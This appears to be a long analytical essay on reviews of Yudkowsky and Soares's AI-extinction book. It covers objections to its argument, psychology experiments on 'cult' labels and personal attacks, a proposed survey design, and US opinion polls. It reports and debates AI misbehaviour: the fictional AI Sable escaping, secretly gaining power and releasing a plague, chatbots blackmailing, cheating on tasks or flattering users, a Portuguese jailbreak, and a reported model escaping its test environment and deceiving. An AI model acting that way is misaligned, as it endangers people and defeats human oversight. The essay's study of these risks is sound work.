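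| TLS, Marcus | Sept. | Ornament | 2, 3, 4 | Mixed |
| Transformer, Hashim | Sept. | Ornament | 3, 5 | Mixed |
| The Argument, Piper | Sept. | Ornament | 2, 5 | Mixed |
| Vox, Samuel | Sept. | Ornament | None; compares the case with a rival view | Mixed |
| Observer, Leslie | 28 Sept. | Ornament | 2, 3, 4, in general terms | Mixed |
| Lawfare, Kraus | 5 Dec. | Ornament | 2, 4, 5 | Mixed |
| New York Times, Marche | 27 Aug. | Cue | None | Unfavorable |
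| New Scientist, Aron | 8 Sept. | None | 2 | Unfavorable |
| The Atlantic, Becker | 19 Sept. | None | 2, 3, 4 | Unfavorable |
| Asterisk, Collier | Sept. | None | 2, 4, 5 | Unfavorable |
| Washington Post, Byron | 28 Sept. | Cue | None | Unfavorable |
| The Spectator, Ball | 18 Oct. | Cue | 2, 3, 4, 5 | Unfavorable |
| New Statesman, Watkins | 28 Oct. | Cue | 4, in passing | Unfavorable |

Of the 20 reviewers, six reach a favorable verdict, seven a mixed one and seven an unfavorable one. Seven use no religious language, eight use it as ornament, five use it as a cue, and none uses it as a premise. No reviewer disputes step 1 of the argument. Eight object to step 2, five to step 3, eight to step 4 and seven to step 5.

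Hostile wording did not rule out engagement with the argument. Three of the five reviewers who used a religious cue disputed a step, as did nine of the other fifteen, which is 60 percent in both groups. Leaving out favorable reviewers is fairer, since they had little reason to dispute anything, and makes the comparison three of five against eight of nine. With so few reviewers, that difference could be due to chance. Only three of the fourteen critical or mixed reviewers disputed nothing, and chance alone would put at least two of them among the five with cues about 27 percent of the time. Ball mentioned a murderous cult and made real objections in the same short review, while Collier was severe without using religious language.

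### Malice, wanting and long odds

Despite its title, Marcus's review "AI armageddon?", which Zvi quotes at length, is mostly about the book's reasoning. Marcus agrees that nobody has solved the alignment problem, that superintelligence might come relatively soon and be dangerous, and that the short-term benefits of AI may not be worth the long-term risks. He then reduces the book to three premises, which are that superintelligence is coming, that it will try to eliminate everyone, and that the only thing people can do about it is not build it. He finds the last two much weaker than Yudkowsky and Soares do.

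Marcus points out that existing AIs have shown no malice. Zvi answers that the book predicts only indifference. This answer seems right, so Marcus's observation barely weakens steps 2 and 3.

Marcus's doubts about step 4 are more serious. He quotes the Prussian general Helmuth von Moltke's remark that no plan survives contact with the enemy, and expects people to fight back after a first attack. He also sees a statistical mistake in the middle of the book, which tells the story of Sable, a fictional AI that escapes from its company, builds up power in secret and releases a plague. Marcus writes that so many unlikely things have to go right for Sable that it is very unlikely to succeed.

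Five events that each have an even chance will all happen only about 3 percent of the time (0.5^5). Zvi objects that Sable tries many things at once and keeps backup plans, rather than following a single chain. If an AI had fifty independent routes to power, each with that 3 percent chance, at least one would succeed about 80 percent of the time. But the routes probably would not be independent, because a failed attempt could alert people and close off the others. So Marcus is right that the story is improbable as told, though this doesn't show that defeat is improbable. His own summary, in *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, was "Don't panic. Don't dismiss." Zvi adds that a large chance of losing would be reason enough not to build such an AI.

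Aron found the book "extremely readable" but its argument "fatally flawed." According to Zvi, the only flaw Aron identifies concerns the meaning of "wanting." If Aron's complaint is that machines have no desires, the book already answers it by defining "wanting" in terms of behavior. A version of the objection that is harder to answer is that the book's example, the chess program Stockfish, has one fixed goal because chess has one, while a general AI might pursue a different aim in every conversation and have no lasting goal of its own. Yudkowsky and Soares would then have to rely on their claim that long, difficult tasks train persistence into a system.

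Aron concludes that people would do better to work on "problems of science fact" such as climate change. That is good advice if the argument fails, but it is not a further reason to think the argument fails.

### Sharing the planet

Shakeel Hashim made the clearest objection to step 3, in Transformer. He grants that a superintelligence's goals might differ from people's, but doesn't see why this must end in extermination. He notes that people keep monkeys around, although getting rid of them might serve human aims better. A reader replied that more than half of primate species are endangered, mostly as a side effect of logging and farming. The reply weakens the comparison but doesn't refute it, because some people try to save monkeys, and a superintelligence might similarly try to save people.

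One of Zvi's readers argued instead that a superintelligence would be insane to kill the millions of people in the supply chain that replaces its worn-out chips. People would care about ants, the reader wrote, if human minds ran on anthills. This is a good reason for an AI to wait, but only until robots can run the mines and factories. The reader doubted that robots could ever run the whole chain, but still thought a loss of human control was a major risk.

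### One try or many

Collier mainly criticizes the book's statement that "humanity only gets one shot at the real test." Much of the confidence in step 2 depends on that statement, because developers who could learn from failures might correct an AI's goals in time. Collier thinks it holds only if AI leaps from manageable to overwhelming, so that lessons from earlier systems no longer apply. She complains that the book covers such a leap in two sentences of its introduction and never defends the idea. She writes that most people working on the problem expect enough continuity for present research to stay useful.

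Collier also accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of using evidence only when it suits them. They cite the fact that developers grow AIs as a reason to expect strange goals, but Yudkowsky reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he assumed that programmers would write AIs by hand. Growing AIs might even help, since they learn from human writing. The book also cites Sydney, the Microsoft chatbot that tried to break up the journalist Kevin Roose's marriage, as an example of alien behavior. Collier responds that Sydney acted like a jealous ex-girlfriend, which she finds perfectly comprehensible, and that such hostility had become extremely rare by September 2025, when ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users.

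Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that the book's argument does not depend on a sudden leap in AI capability. Sable, the AI in the book's scenario, cannot improve itself much until people have already lost, and the book says there might be thousands of such AIs instead of one. Harms compares the situation to an asteroid that astronomers notice late. Engineers would know a lot from earlier space missions, but they would still get only one attempt to deflect it. He argues that studying weaker AIs is similarly useful but probably insufficient, because a weak AI's failed attempt to seize power would not teach anyone what it is like to face one that could succeed.

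Collier answered in the comments on *Contra Collier on IABIED*. She conceded that she had described the leap in too extreme terms, but stood by her main point. Harms had defined the danger as a superintelligence *capable* of taking over the world, which she thinks assumes what he ought to prove. She expects a wide range of AIs that outperform human experts but still can't defeat everybody, because intelligence can't overcome some obstacles. The biologists she had asked thought that the bioengineering in stories like Sable's would require many slow experiments in the real world.

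Harms and Collier partly agree. Even gradual progress must at some point produce the first AI that could win, so Harms is right that there is a last test nobody can repeat. But gradual progress also makes it more likely that developers will have learned enough to pass it, and the book mostly asserts that they won't have. Another commenter pointed out that the book does offer some evidence. Companies trained chatbots, in English, to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes, but in 2024 users could still get around the training by asking in Portuguese. Collier replied that plenty of other safeguards had worked. She added that the choice of adjectives settles the outcome of the Sable story, because the safeguards are "shallow" and the AI's abilities are "deep."

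The record since 2008 partly supports Collier. Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would go from the level of a village idiot to that of Einstein in almost no time, but it has spent years between the two. Jeffrey Ladish, whom Zvi quotes, agrees with much of the book but thinks researchers might be able to use these years to get help with safety from AIs that are not yet strongly superhuman. Zvi expected AI to stay in that range for years rather than decades, and those years are passing quickly. In 2025 Collier could still write that AIs struggled to carry out long-term plans. By December 2026, AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The phrase "fancy autocomplete", from the title of Karpf's discussion of the book, became outdated even faster.

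### Kraus's three questions

Kraus says the book doesn't settle how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would win, or what will happen before anyone builds superhuman AI.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that alignment is difficult (step 2) by comparing it to building space probes, nuclear reactors and secure computer systems, where small mistakes can be fatal. Kraus replies that comparisons are risky for a technology with no clear precedent. The book's website admits that some comparisons make alignment look easier, then lists ways in which superintelligence would be worse than nuclear weapons, which do not copy or improve themselves. Kraus calls this just another analogy, because one could as easily say that nuclear weapons grew out of lethal explosives, whereas AI has grown out of fairly harmless chat assistants. He also thinks the analogy with evolution leaves out the engineers, since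 nobody supervised evolution, paused it to check progress, or tested the results and made changes.

Kraus thinks that perhaps the best reason for optimism is that AI could help solve the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to invent a solution would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people can't tell which proposed solutions are right. By late 2026 AI was doing a growing share of the leading companies' research, so it can contribute ideas. It is still disputed whether people can identify the good ones, and they might not discover a wrong choice until it was too late.

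Kraus objects to step 4, the claim that the AI would win, on the grounds that intelligence is not the same as power. Sable succeeds because its makers ignore warnings and guard its files badly, and because laboratories let it start a pandemic. All of these people could be more careful. Cheap AI models could also read everything a more powerful one writes and look for signs of plotting. By the time a superintelligence appeared, there might be billions of other capable AIs with reasons to oppose it. The authors answer that those AIs might side with one another against people, since nobody would know how to steer them either. This objection therefore depends on whether step 2 is correct.

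Kraus's third question is about the story's setting. By the end of its training, Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, which Kraus calls arguably the most important unsolved problem in mathematics. Yet its makers do no real safety testing, the world has no meaningful AI regulation, and nobody suspects an AI of causing the plague. Kraus found this unrealistic for the world of 2025 and even less plausible for one with an AI that capable.

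That world arrived in one respect in November 2026, when the Riemann hypothesis was proved with AI. Companies and government institutes test leading models for dangerous abilities, and the European Union has an AI law, so Kraus was right that society would be somewhat more alert to the danger than it is in the story. The proof also shows that an AI can reach Sable's level in mathematics without being able to conquer the world, which fits Kraus's distinction between intelligence and power. However, Yudkowsky and Soares offer Sable as one possible story, not a forecast, and testing helps only if it reveals the goals that matter and people act on the results.

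Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, raised a similar concern. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, he called the first two parts the best available explanation of the danger for general readers, but the thesis did not persuade him. According to Zvi, Shlegeris has reservations because he expects the world to change in important ways before superintelligence arrives. Kraus ends by warning skeptics that it is too early to declare victory, since even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

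### The demand for evidence

Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* complains that Yudkowsky and Soares make an extraordinary claim and support it with "a daisy chain of thought experiments." Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu make the same complaint much more fully in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, first published on the website of their company, Mechanize. They begin by saying that critics accuse them of doing work that will destroy the world. They would obviously like MIRI to be wrong, but their arguments are worth considering.

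Barnett and his colleagues first dispute the comparison with evolution in step 2. Natural selection can change only the genome, which stores none of what a person learns in life. A human genome holds somewhat less than a gigabyte of information, while a brain has perhaps a hundred trillion connections, so evolution had very coarse control over what people came to want. Training an AI adjusts every number in its network directly, which they think is more like bringing up a child than like evolution. A child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will very likely condemn it too, so in that case "you do get what you train for."

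The difference they describe is real, and it makes evolution a weaker guide than the book suggests. But people can adjust every number in a model without knowing which ones produce a goal. MIRI's point that different goals can produce the same good behavior in training still holds. Upbringing also works on brains that already have a human capacity for shame and affection, and it sometimes fails.

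The economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's old debating partner, argued that if nobody can predict from a mind's training what it will want once it is far more powerful, the book's reasoning would justify similar fears about almost any change. Zvi replied that Hanson was attacking the claim that training reveals nothing, which is much stronger than the book's claim that it reveals little.

Barnett and his colleagues then address the six kinds of evidence that the book's website gives for "alien drives." These include an AI that resorted to blackmail, one that cheated on programming tasks, one that praised Hitler, and chatbots that flattered users or encouraged their delusions. They write that this behavior is bad but recognizably human, so it fits a theory of human drives better than one of alien drives, and that it is also rare.

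They have a good point about the word "alien," but it doesn't help much with safety. One reader of the essay on the EA Forum remarked that a superintelligent *human* might well be a disaster, because people want different things and often put themselves first. Step 3 requires only goals that leave too little room for other people, and some humans have had such goals.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that a chatbot's friendliness is poor evidence about its goals, because developers trained it until it acted friendly. Barnett and his colleagues respond that a coworker's homemade cookies could be part of a plot to poison everyone, but nobody should think so without specific evidence. People trust the coworker partly because they know a great deal about coworkers, and nobody has comparable experience of AIs that could get away with taking power. If a safe AI and a scheming one would chat equally politely,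 a polite chat isn't evidence either way. But a less capable schemer would sometimes give itself away, so a long record without plots, across many systems and situations, is some evidence of safety.

The essay's title calls MIRI's theory unfalsifiable, which is in some tension with its argument. The essay says that the theory "would most naturally predict" AIs plotting to kill everyone, and that people rarely if ever catch them doing it. If so, the theory makes a prediction that can be tested, and the evidence is against it. The essay's more exact complaint is that Yudkowsky and Soares always find a way to reconcile the theory with new results.

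The essay also argues for learning by trial and error. Models became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, saw what went wrong and patched it. In the future, AIs may be about as hard to control as Microsoft is now, which nobody can easily shut down but which can't take over the world. People could keep correcting mistakes during that period. Collier makes the same argument, and Harms's reply that corrections made at one level might not work at the next applies here too.

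Near the end, Barnett and his colleagues call the book's method "more theology than science," by which they mean that it relies on untestable theories about ideal beings, long chains of abstract reasoning, loosely defined concepts, allegories, and a final day that divides everything into before and after. They also say it would be unfair to dismiss Yudkowsky and Soares just by calling them religious leaders. They base the religious comparison on their objections, which would be just as strong without it.

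### An argument or a worldview

Samuel's Vox headline says the "AI doomers" have no argument, and the word "selling" suggests that they want something from the reader. Her article is much fairer. She explains why developers can't read an AI's workings (step 1) and describes chatbots that flattered people into psychosis even though nobody trained them to. She found many of the book's arguments "alarmingly compelling."

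Samuel then read people who regard AI as a normal technology, important in the way electricity was, that society can adapt to with research and regulation. They seemed compelling too. She trained in philosophy and is used to judging which of two arguments is stronger, but here she kept switching between them, as people do with the drawing that looks like a rabbit and then a duck. She concluded that these were two worldviews, each a bundle of assumptions, evidence, ways of reading evidence, and values. A reader who sees a worldview only as a whole may not notice a faulty part.

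This account helps explain why the two camps learn so little from the same facts, as well as some of the certainty. Soares, who puts the odds of disaster above 95 percent, told her that even the word "risk" was wrong, since people in a car speeding toward a cliff don't discuss "gravity risk." Yudkowsky's hope that superintelligence will one day help people settle other solar systems reflects a value that many readers won't share.

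Someone with a worldview can still have an argument, and other reviewers assessed MIRI's argument claim by claim, agreeing with some parts and not others. Marcus accepts that superintelligence may come soon but doubts that it would certainly win. Collier thinks it would probably be inclined toward world domination but rejects the claim that present research can't help.

Kelsey Piper, writing in The Argument, engages most fully with the book's reasoning. She knows and likes Yudkowsky but considers this irrelevant to whether the book is right. She identifies three premises that the book defends openly: a superintelligence could destroy humanity, it would almost surely want something that leads it to do so as a side effect, and every existing plan to prevent this will fail. She also identifies two that the book hardly defends, that nobody can build a superintelligence that just answers questions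 well and has no long-term goals, and that waiting for more warning signs makes no sense.

Piper is convinced by the first premise, partly because she is a parent. Small children who try to fool her don't know what gives them away, such as the superglue all over a five-year-old's hands, and she thinks plans to imprison a superintelligence would look just as naive to it. She was uncertain about the second premise before reading the book and remained so afterward. Nobody can yet train a chatbot to be reliably kind to a suicidal user, but a chatbot will answer "four" every time someone asks for two plus two. She can't tell which of these behaviors a superintelligence's goals would resemble.

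Piper thinks most intelligent disagreement with the book is about its undefended premise that superintelligence brings long-term goals with it, since many people imagine only a much better ChatGPT. Companies are making that picture harder to believe by building agents that act on their own. She guessed that the leading companies would produce AI that is superintelligent in some respects but far from it in general. At the end of 2026, that guess still looks reasonable. AI has beaten the best mathematicians to famous proofs, but it does not yet outperform people at practically every mental task.

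### How much certainty a halt requires

Several critics object mainly to the word "everyone" and the certainty behind it. Collier would accept a book called *If Anyone Builds It, There's an Unacceptably High Chance We Might All Die*. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* records a similar objection from William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism. A defender of the book had argued that nobody can be more than 90 percent sure that all the reassuring assumptions hold, which leaves at least a 10 percent chance of ruin. MacAskill answered that the book does not argue for a 10 percent chance, and that he knew of nobody who put the risk that low and also thought a worldwide moratorium was the only way to reduce it.

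He is right about the book, and his answer matters for step 5. If the risk is 95 percent, almost any measure that might work is worth trying. A 10 percent risk is still enormous, but it gives a reader more reason to compare a halt with less drastic measures, and to ask how likely a halt is to start a war or entrench a government.

Piper explains the disagreement with an airplane analogy. Some people who fear AI want to run more tests before they demand anything drastic. Yudkowsky thinks that if a plane has an even chance of crashing, the airline should ground it first and call in the engineers afterward. Piper counts herself among the cautious group and doubts that the world will give up the promised wealth without proof of the danger. She also thinks that no company has the right to take this risk and that the government should forbid companies from trying. She writes that if Microsoft had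 a nuclear weapons program, people would not spend much time wondering whether the company was overselling it.

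## Experiments on the word "cult" and on attacks against scientists

The blogger Simanaitis skipped the book after reading the Scientology line, but one reader is weak evidence. Psychologists have tested how a group's name changes people's opinion of it, and how a personal attack on a scientist changes their opinion of the scientist's claims. Other researchers have tested warnings about AI. Nobody seems to have shown people MIRI's case with and without the word "cult," so there is only indirect evidence of the word's effect on MIRI.

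### One story, three groups

The psychologist Jeffrey Pfeifer ran the best-known experiment on the label, in *The Psychological Framing of Cults* (1992). Participants read about a young man who joins a group and goes through its indoctrination, in accounts that differed only in the group's name. Some read that it was the Moonies, the popular name for Sun Myung Moon's Unification Church, and others that it was the Marines or the Catholic Church. Participants then rated the group's techniques and the young man.

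The group's name affected the ratings by more than chance would likely explain, though that doesn't mean the difference was large. Pfeifer also found that most of what participants knew about cults was secondhand. They seem to have judged the indoctrination partly by what they already thought of the group, rather than only by what they had just read. That can be reasonable, since people who know that the Marines answer to an elected government may fill the gaps in a story differently. Pfeifer's participants judged how a group treats a recruit, not whether its beliefs were true.

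In a Nebraska survey, Paul Olson found that people were less accepting of "cults" than of "new religious movements" (*The public perception of "cults" and "new religious movements"*, 2006). This supports the scholars who avoid the word "cult." Some of the difference may come from the groups people imagine, since "cult" may make them think of a mass suicide.

Many people also imagine that cult members cannot think for themselves. In *A critique of brainwashing claims*, the sociologist Richardson collects several older American surveys about brainwashing. In one, 78 percent of 383 people in Nevada believed in brainwashing, and 30 percent agreed that it takes brainwashing to make someone join a cult. In a survey of 1,000 New York residents before Moon's trial for tax evasion, 43 percent agreed with a similar statement. Richardson thinks this picture is mostly wrong, because such groups are bad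 at keeping people. More than 57,000 young people joined the Family, formerly the Children of God, over 25 years, but it ended up with about 3,000 adult members.

This belief could do MIRI more harm than a general dislike of cults. A reader who accepts the label can treat everyone in the community who agrees with Yudkowsky, including people who tried and failed to refute him, like the guru's followers in Goldman's example.

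### One sentence about a scientist

In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018) compared personal attacks with criticism of evidence. They ran the same experiment on 439 American college students and then on 199 adults from 39 states. Participants read 24 short scientific claims, half of them included to disguise the purpose of the study. The other twelve concerned unfamiliar or invented subjects. In one, a Dr. Martinez says that a chemical in a foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers.

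Six of the twelve claims each participant read stood alone, and a different kind of sentence followed each of the other six. One kind criticized the research, for instance by noting that Martinez had no control group. Another stated that investigators had caught him fabricating data in this research, and a third that they had caught him doing so in an earlier paper. The other three stated that he was a paid consultant to the manufacturer, that he had graduated from a university with very low standards, and that his peers considered him a sloppy researcher.

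Barnes and colleagues told participants to rate each claim, not the scientist, from 1 (strongly favor) to 6 (strongly oppose). They then measured each rating's shift against the claim, relative to the average rating of the same claim on its own. The table gives the average shift in points, followed in brackets by Cohen's *d*, which is the average shift divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual shifts vary. For the flawed study, the students' *d* is 0.63 ÷ 1.43 = 0.44. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

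| What the added sentence alleged | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in the study | 0.63 (0.44) | 0.57 (0.39) |
| Fabricated data in this study | 0.70 (0.51) | 0.67 (0.50) |
| Fabricated data in an earlier paper | 0.79 (0.58) | 0.93 (0.65) |
| A financial conflict of interest | 0.59 (0.41) | 0.83 (0.58) |
| A degree from a poor university | 0.07 (0.05) | 0.07 (0.06) |
| A reputation for sloppy work | 0.15 (0.11) | 0.12 (0.08) |

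Only the first four allegations had a reliable effect, and the differences among them were small enough to be due to chance. Alleging that a scientist was on a company's payroll hurt a claim about as much as alleging that the study had no control group. Barnes and colleagues had expected criticism of the evidence to do more damage than any purely personal attack.

They explain the pattern by dividing trust into three parts: ability, integrity and benevolence (meaning well toward others). Fraud and conflicts of interest threaten integrity and benevolence, while a poor degree or a reputation for sloppy work threatens only ability. Participants apparently cared more about whether a scientist was honest than about whether he was good at his job. An allegation of fraud in the study itself, which attacks both the scientist and the data, had no more effect than a flaw alone, perhaps because people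 who have already lost their trust have little more to lose.

If this pattern holds for MIRI, the charges against it should have different effects. Bender and Hanna's remark about Malo Bourgon's fund-raising alleges a conflict of interest, the kind of charge that moved people. "Cult leader" should also do damage, because it suggests someone who exploits his followers. "Doomsday preacher" is harder to classify, but it is closer to an attack on ability, since a preacher may be sincere and wrong. Adam Becker's "useful idiots" is too, since he grants that the people he describes are sincere.

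The participants may not have reasoned badly, since they had only a stranger's word to judge by, while the book also gives its readers reasons. Participants also read the allegations as established facts, but many readers can tell that a reviewer's joke about Scientology isn't an ethics committee's finding.

How much a motive matters may also depend on the audience. Barnes and colleagues cite a study in which scientists rated the quality of a researcher's methods as much more important to credibility than the source of funding. Scientists can judge methods better than most people can. They were also reporting what they thought should matter, and people who sincerely say that funding matters little can still react to it.

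Personal attacks can also pass for fair questions. *Toward an experimental account of argumentation* reviews two experiments in which people read short dialogues and rated, on a seven-point scale, how reasonable the second speaker's reply was. As the researchers expected, people rated an abusive reply as less unreasonable when it looked like a challenge to the first speaker's authority, even when that speaker had not relied on any authority. A critic who answers the five steps by asking why anybody should listen to a self-taught guru may seem more reasonable for the same reason.

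### From a label to a judgment

A label could affect what people think of the book by lowering their trust, and also by changing how closely they read. Barnes and colleagues describe research suggesting that people who lack the time or knowledge to evaluate a scientific claim first decide whom to trust. A reader who sees "doomsday preacher" in the third paragraph of a profile can make that decision before reading any of the five steps, and may then skim the rest.

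The "cult" label might also make people reluctant to be seen agreeing. Someone could find the book convincing and still not mention it at work, for fear of looking like a recruit. Others would then hear fewer sensible people taking the idea seriously. Scott Aaronson has said of the many people who don't reason from a model of the world, "They believe what their friends believe, or what has good epistemic vibes."

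The experiments on scientists support only the first of these routes. Participants had to read every claim and gave their answers on a questionnaire, so the experiments couldn't test whether people would lose interest and stop reading, or what they would say to their friends.

### Warnings about AI

Several recent studies are closer to MIRI's subject. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether alarming news about AI draws attention away from present harms. Their three experiments, with a total of 10,800 participants, also show how alarm affects belief. Some participants saw five headlines with opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, while a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone uniform.

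The frightening headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing such a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in one experiment and 0.25 in another. The effect was weaker on a ten-point scale and could have been due to chance. So people do not automatically dismiss an alarming message. But Hoes and Gilardi did not measure trust in the source, and a newspaper's sober style may have made the warnings more believable than a man in a golden top hat would have.

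Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) disagree with MIRI about how the public will react to stark warnings. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they argue that people defend themselves against reminders of death, so most of the public will probably dismiss a message as stark as the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They concede that they have no direct experimental evidence that people react this way to warnings about AI.

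They tested which messages people found most compelling as a reason to act, for instance by signing a petition. In October 2025 they gave 1,063 Americans 18 messages on six themes. Each participant answered 15 questions, each of which showed four random messages and asked for the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children, and messages about extinction scored lowest.

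The result doesn't contradict Hoes and Gilardi's. In a ranking, some theme has to come last even if all six are persuasive, and a person may believe that AI could kill everyone but find job loss a better reason to sign something. The result is still a reason for caution about using the title as a campaign slogan. Trippenbach and colleagues come from advocacy and campaign organizations, so they may have hoped to find clear advice to give, but the method makes it hard for researchers to influence the answers once they have written the messages.

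The polling firm Engagious came closest to varying who delivers the warning. It ran dial tests, in which people turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each sentence. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In July, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as reasons to fear catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

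In August, the firm wrote a new script that replaced the three men with a recent event, in which an OpenAI model escaped from a closed test environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Risks that had seemed like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible to them. The firm also acknowledged in the script that the subject sounded like science fiction, and participants mentioned films such as *The Terminator* but did not dismiss the risk.

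This suggests that an incident can succeed where famous names fail, which would be useful to an organization with MIRI's reputation. The evidence is thin, though, because Engagious did not assign people to the scripts at random, gives no number of participants, and changed other parts of the script between rounds. Musk, Altman and Amodei also sell AI, so the July result may reveal little about people who want to ban it. In the July round, people supported the six proposed regulations whether or not they feared a catastrophe, so a policy can keep its support even when its advocates have a bad reputation, but none of the six was as drastic as a halt.

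### Soares at Harvard

The one study of MIRI's own case was co-written by Nate Soares of MIRI. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience of Soares's book talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience had 13 minutes for questions. Of about 180 people, 89 completed the survey both before and after the event.

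Respondents estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, if companies went on largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Of the 89 respondents, 54 did not change their estimate, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, 9 raised their estimate and none lowered it, while 2 of the 10 who considered themselves experts lowered theirs and none raised it.

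So the case can persuade newcomers when they hear it at length from the person critics call an extinction prophet. It is unclear how much of the change came from his arguments. The audience met Soares as a guest of Harvard, which may counteract bad press, and some people may have given the answer they thought he wanted, although the survey was anonymous. The study had no comparison group that heard a different talk. It also misses the people the label would affect most, because anyone who had written off MIRI as a cult probably didn't attend.

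### An experiment that would settle more

To measure the effect of the word "cult", an experimenter would have to change only that word. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) shows how easily other things change too. In its survey, AI experts read a randomly chosen passage by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy or the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a neutral article from Wired. Russell summarized the alignment problem, Joy wrote mainly about other technologies, and Aschenbrenner told a vivid story set in the near future. If one passage had more effect than the others, the cause could be its author, its subject or its style.

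A better test would give everyone the same text about superintelligence and vary one remark about Yudkowsky and Soares, using words that newspapers have printed. It should also vary how much of the argument people see. Yudkowsky's claim that argument screens off authority implies that a label should do more damage to a bare assertion than to a case with its reasons. The design could look like this:

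| People | What they read about superintelligence | What they read about the authors |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | The conclusion only | A neutral description |
| 800 | The conclusion only | The cult label, beforehand |
| 800 | All five steps, with reasons | A neutral description |
| 800 | All five steps, with reasons | The cult label, beforehand |
| 400 | All five steps, with reasons | The cult label, afterward |
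| 400 | All five steps, with reasons, then an objection to step 2 | A neutral description |

The group sizes follow from the rule of thumb that an experiment needs about 16/*d*² people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of size *d* between two groups. For a small effect of 0.2, that is 400 people per group. Testing whether the label does more harm to the conclusion than to the full argument means comparing two differences, which requires twice as many people per group. The total of 4,000 participants is smaller than the 4,800 in Hoes and Gilardi's largest experiment.

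Participants would then estimate the probability of each of the first four steps, say whether they support the halt, rate their trust in the authors, and take a short quiz on the argument. If the label lowers belief by ten percentage points among people who saw only the conclusion but by two among those who saw the reasons, then giving reasons reduces the label's effect. If it lowers belief by ten points in both groups, people are ignoring the reasons or cannot judge them. If the label does harm only when it comes first, and those readers also do worse on the quiz, inattention is the likely cause. Comparison with the group that read an objection to step 2 would show whether a label lowers belief as much as a real criticism does. To measure embarrassment, the experimenter could ask everyone whether they would sign a petition for a halt anonymously, and then whether they would sign under their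 own name.

Even this design requires participants to read the article. A separate group could instead choose one article from a list of headlines, and half of the group would see the cult label in the headline about MIRI. The label might put them off or make them curious, and curiosity is presumably one reason newspapers print such words.

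## Public opinion and politics after the book

In the fifteen months after the book came out, the warning that AI could kill everyone spread from book reviews to the US Congress, and the president attacked it in a series of angry posts. Most of this happened in September 2026, a year after the reviews. The immediate causes were AI agents that had escaped their developers' control and a resignation at Anthropic, not anything MIRI did. The cult label may still have reduced support for MIRI in the meantime, perhaps more among some audiences than others, since the public, politicians, AI researchers and safety campaigners heard different things from different people.

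### What the public told pollsters

The book reached the New York Times best-seller list with endorsements from people as different as Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve; the actress Whoopi Goldberg; and Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist. Whatever effect the reviews had, many people bought it. But very few of the more than 260 million adults in the United States read any particular best-seller, so polls are a better guide to what the rest think.

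Worry about AI was already growing before the book came out. YouGov (2025) found that the share of Americans concerned about AI ending the human race rose from 37 percent in March 2025 to 43 percent in June. The June poll had a margin of error of about 4 points. If the March poll had the same margin, the margin on the change is about 5.7 points (4 × √2), which the 6-point rise only just exceeds.

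Later polls used different questions. In early 2026 YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) presented a poll by The Argument, the magazine that published Kelsey Piper's review. Politico commissioned an online poll, and *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) broke down its results by 2024 vote. Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, gives the Politico poll's dates and full range of answers in *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers fear of AI and the pace of its development.

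Three more polls come from organizations with views of their own. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to superintelligence, commissioned Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, published *The AI Safety Majority*. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, polled on a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders, and Common Dreams reported the results.

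| Poll | Dates | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens | Concerned that AI will end the human race? | 43% concerned |
| Bryson Gillette | 29 Sept.–5 Oct. 2025 | 2,000 adults | How should superhuman AI be developed? | 64% never, or only once it is confirmed safe and controllable |
| YouGov | About March 2026 | US adults | Concerned that "a technology" will end the human race? | 41% concerned |
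| The Argument, from Jain | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Is human extinction because of AI likely? | 27% likely |
| AI Policy Institute | June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | No smarter-than-human AI until companies show they can control it? | 82% agree |
| Data for Progress, from Common Dreams | Published 9 Sept. 2026 | More than 1,300 likely voters | Pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence? | 68% support, 25% oppose |
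| Politico, from Landymore and Sputnik | 13–15 Sept. 2026 | More than 2,000 adults | How large is the risk that AI destroys humanity? | 63% at least moderate, including 17% almost certain |
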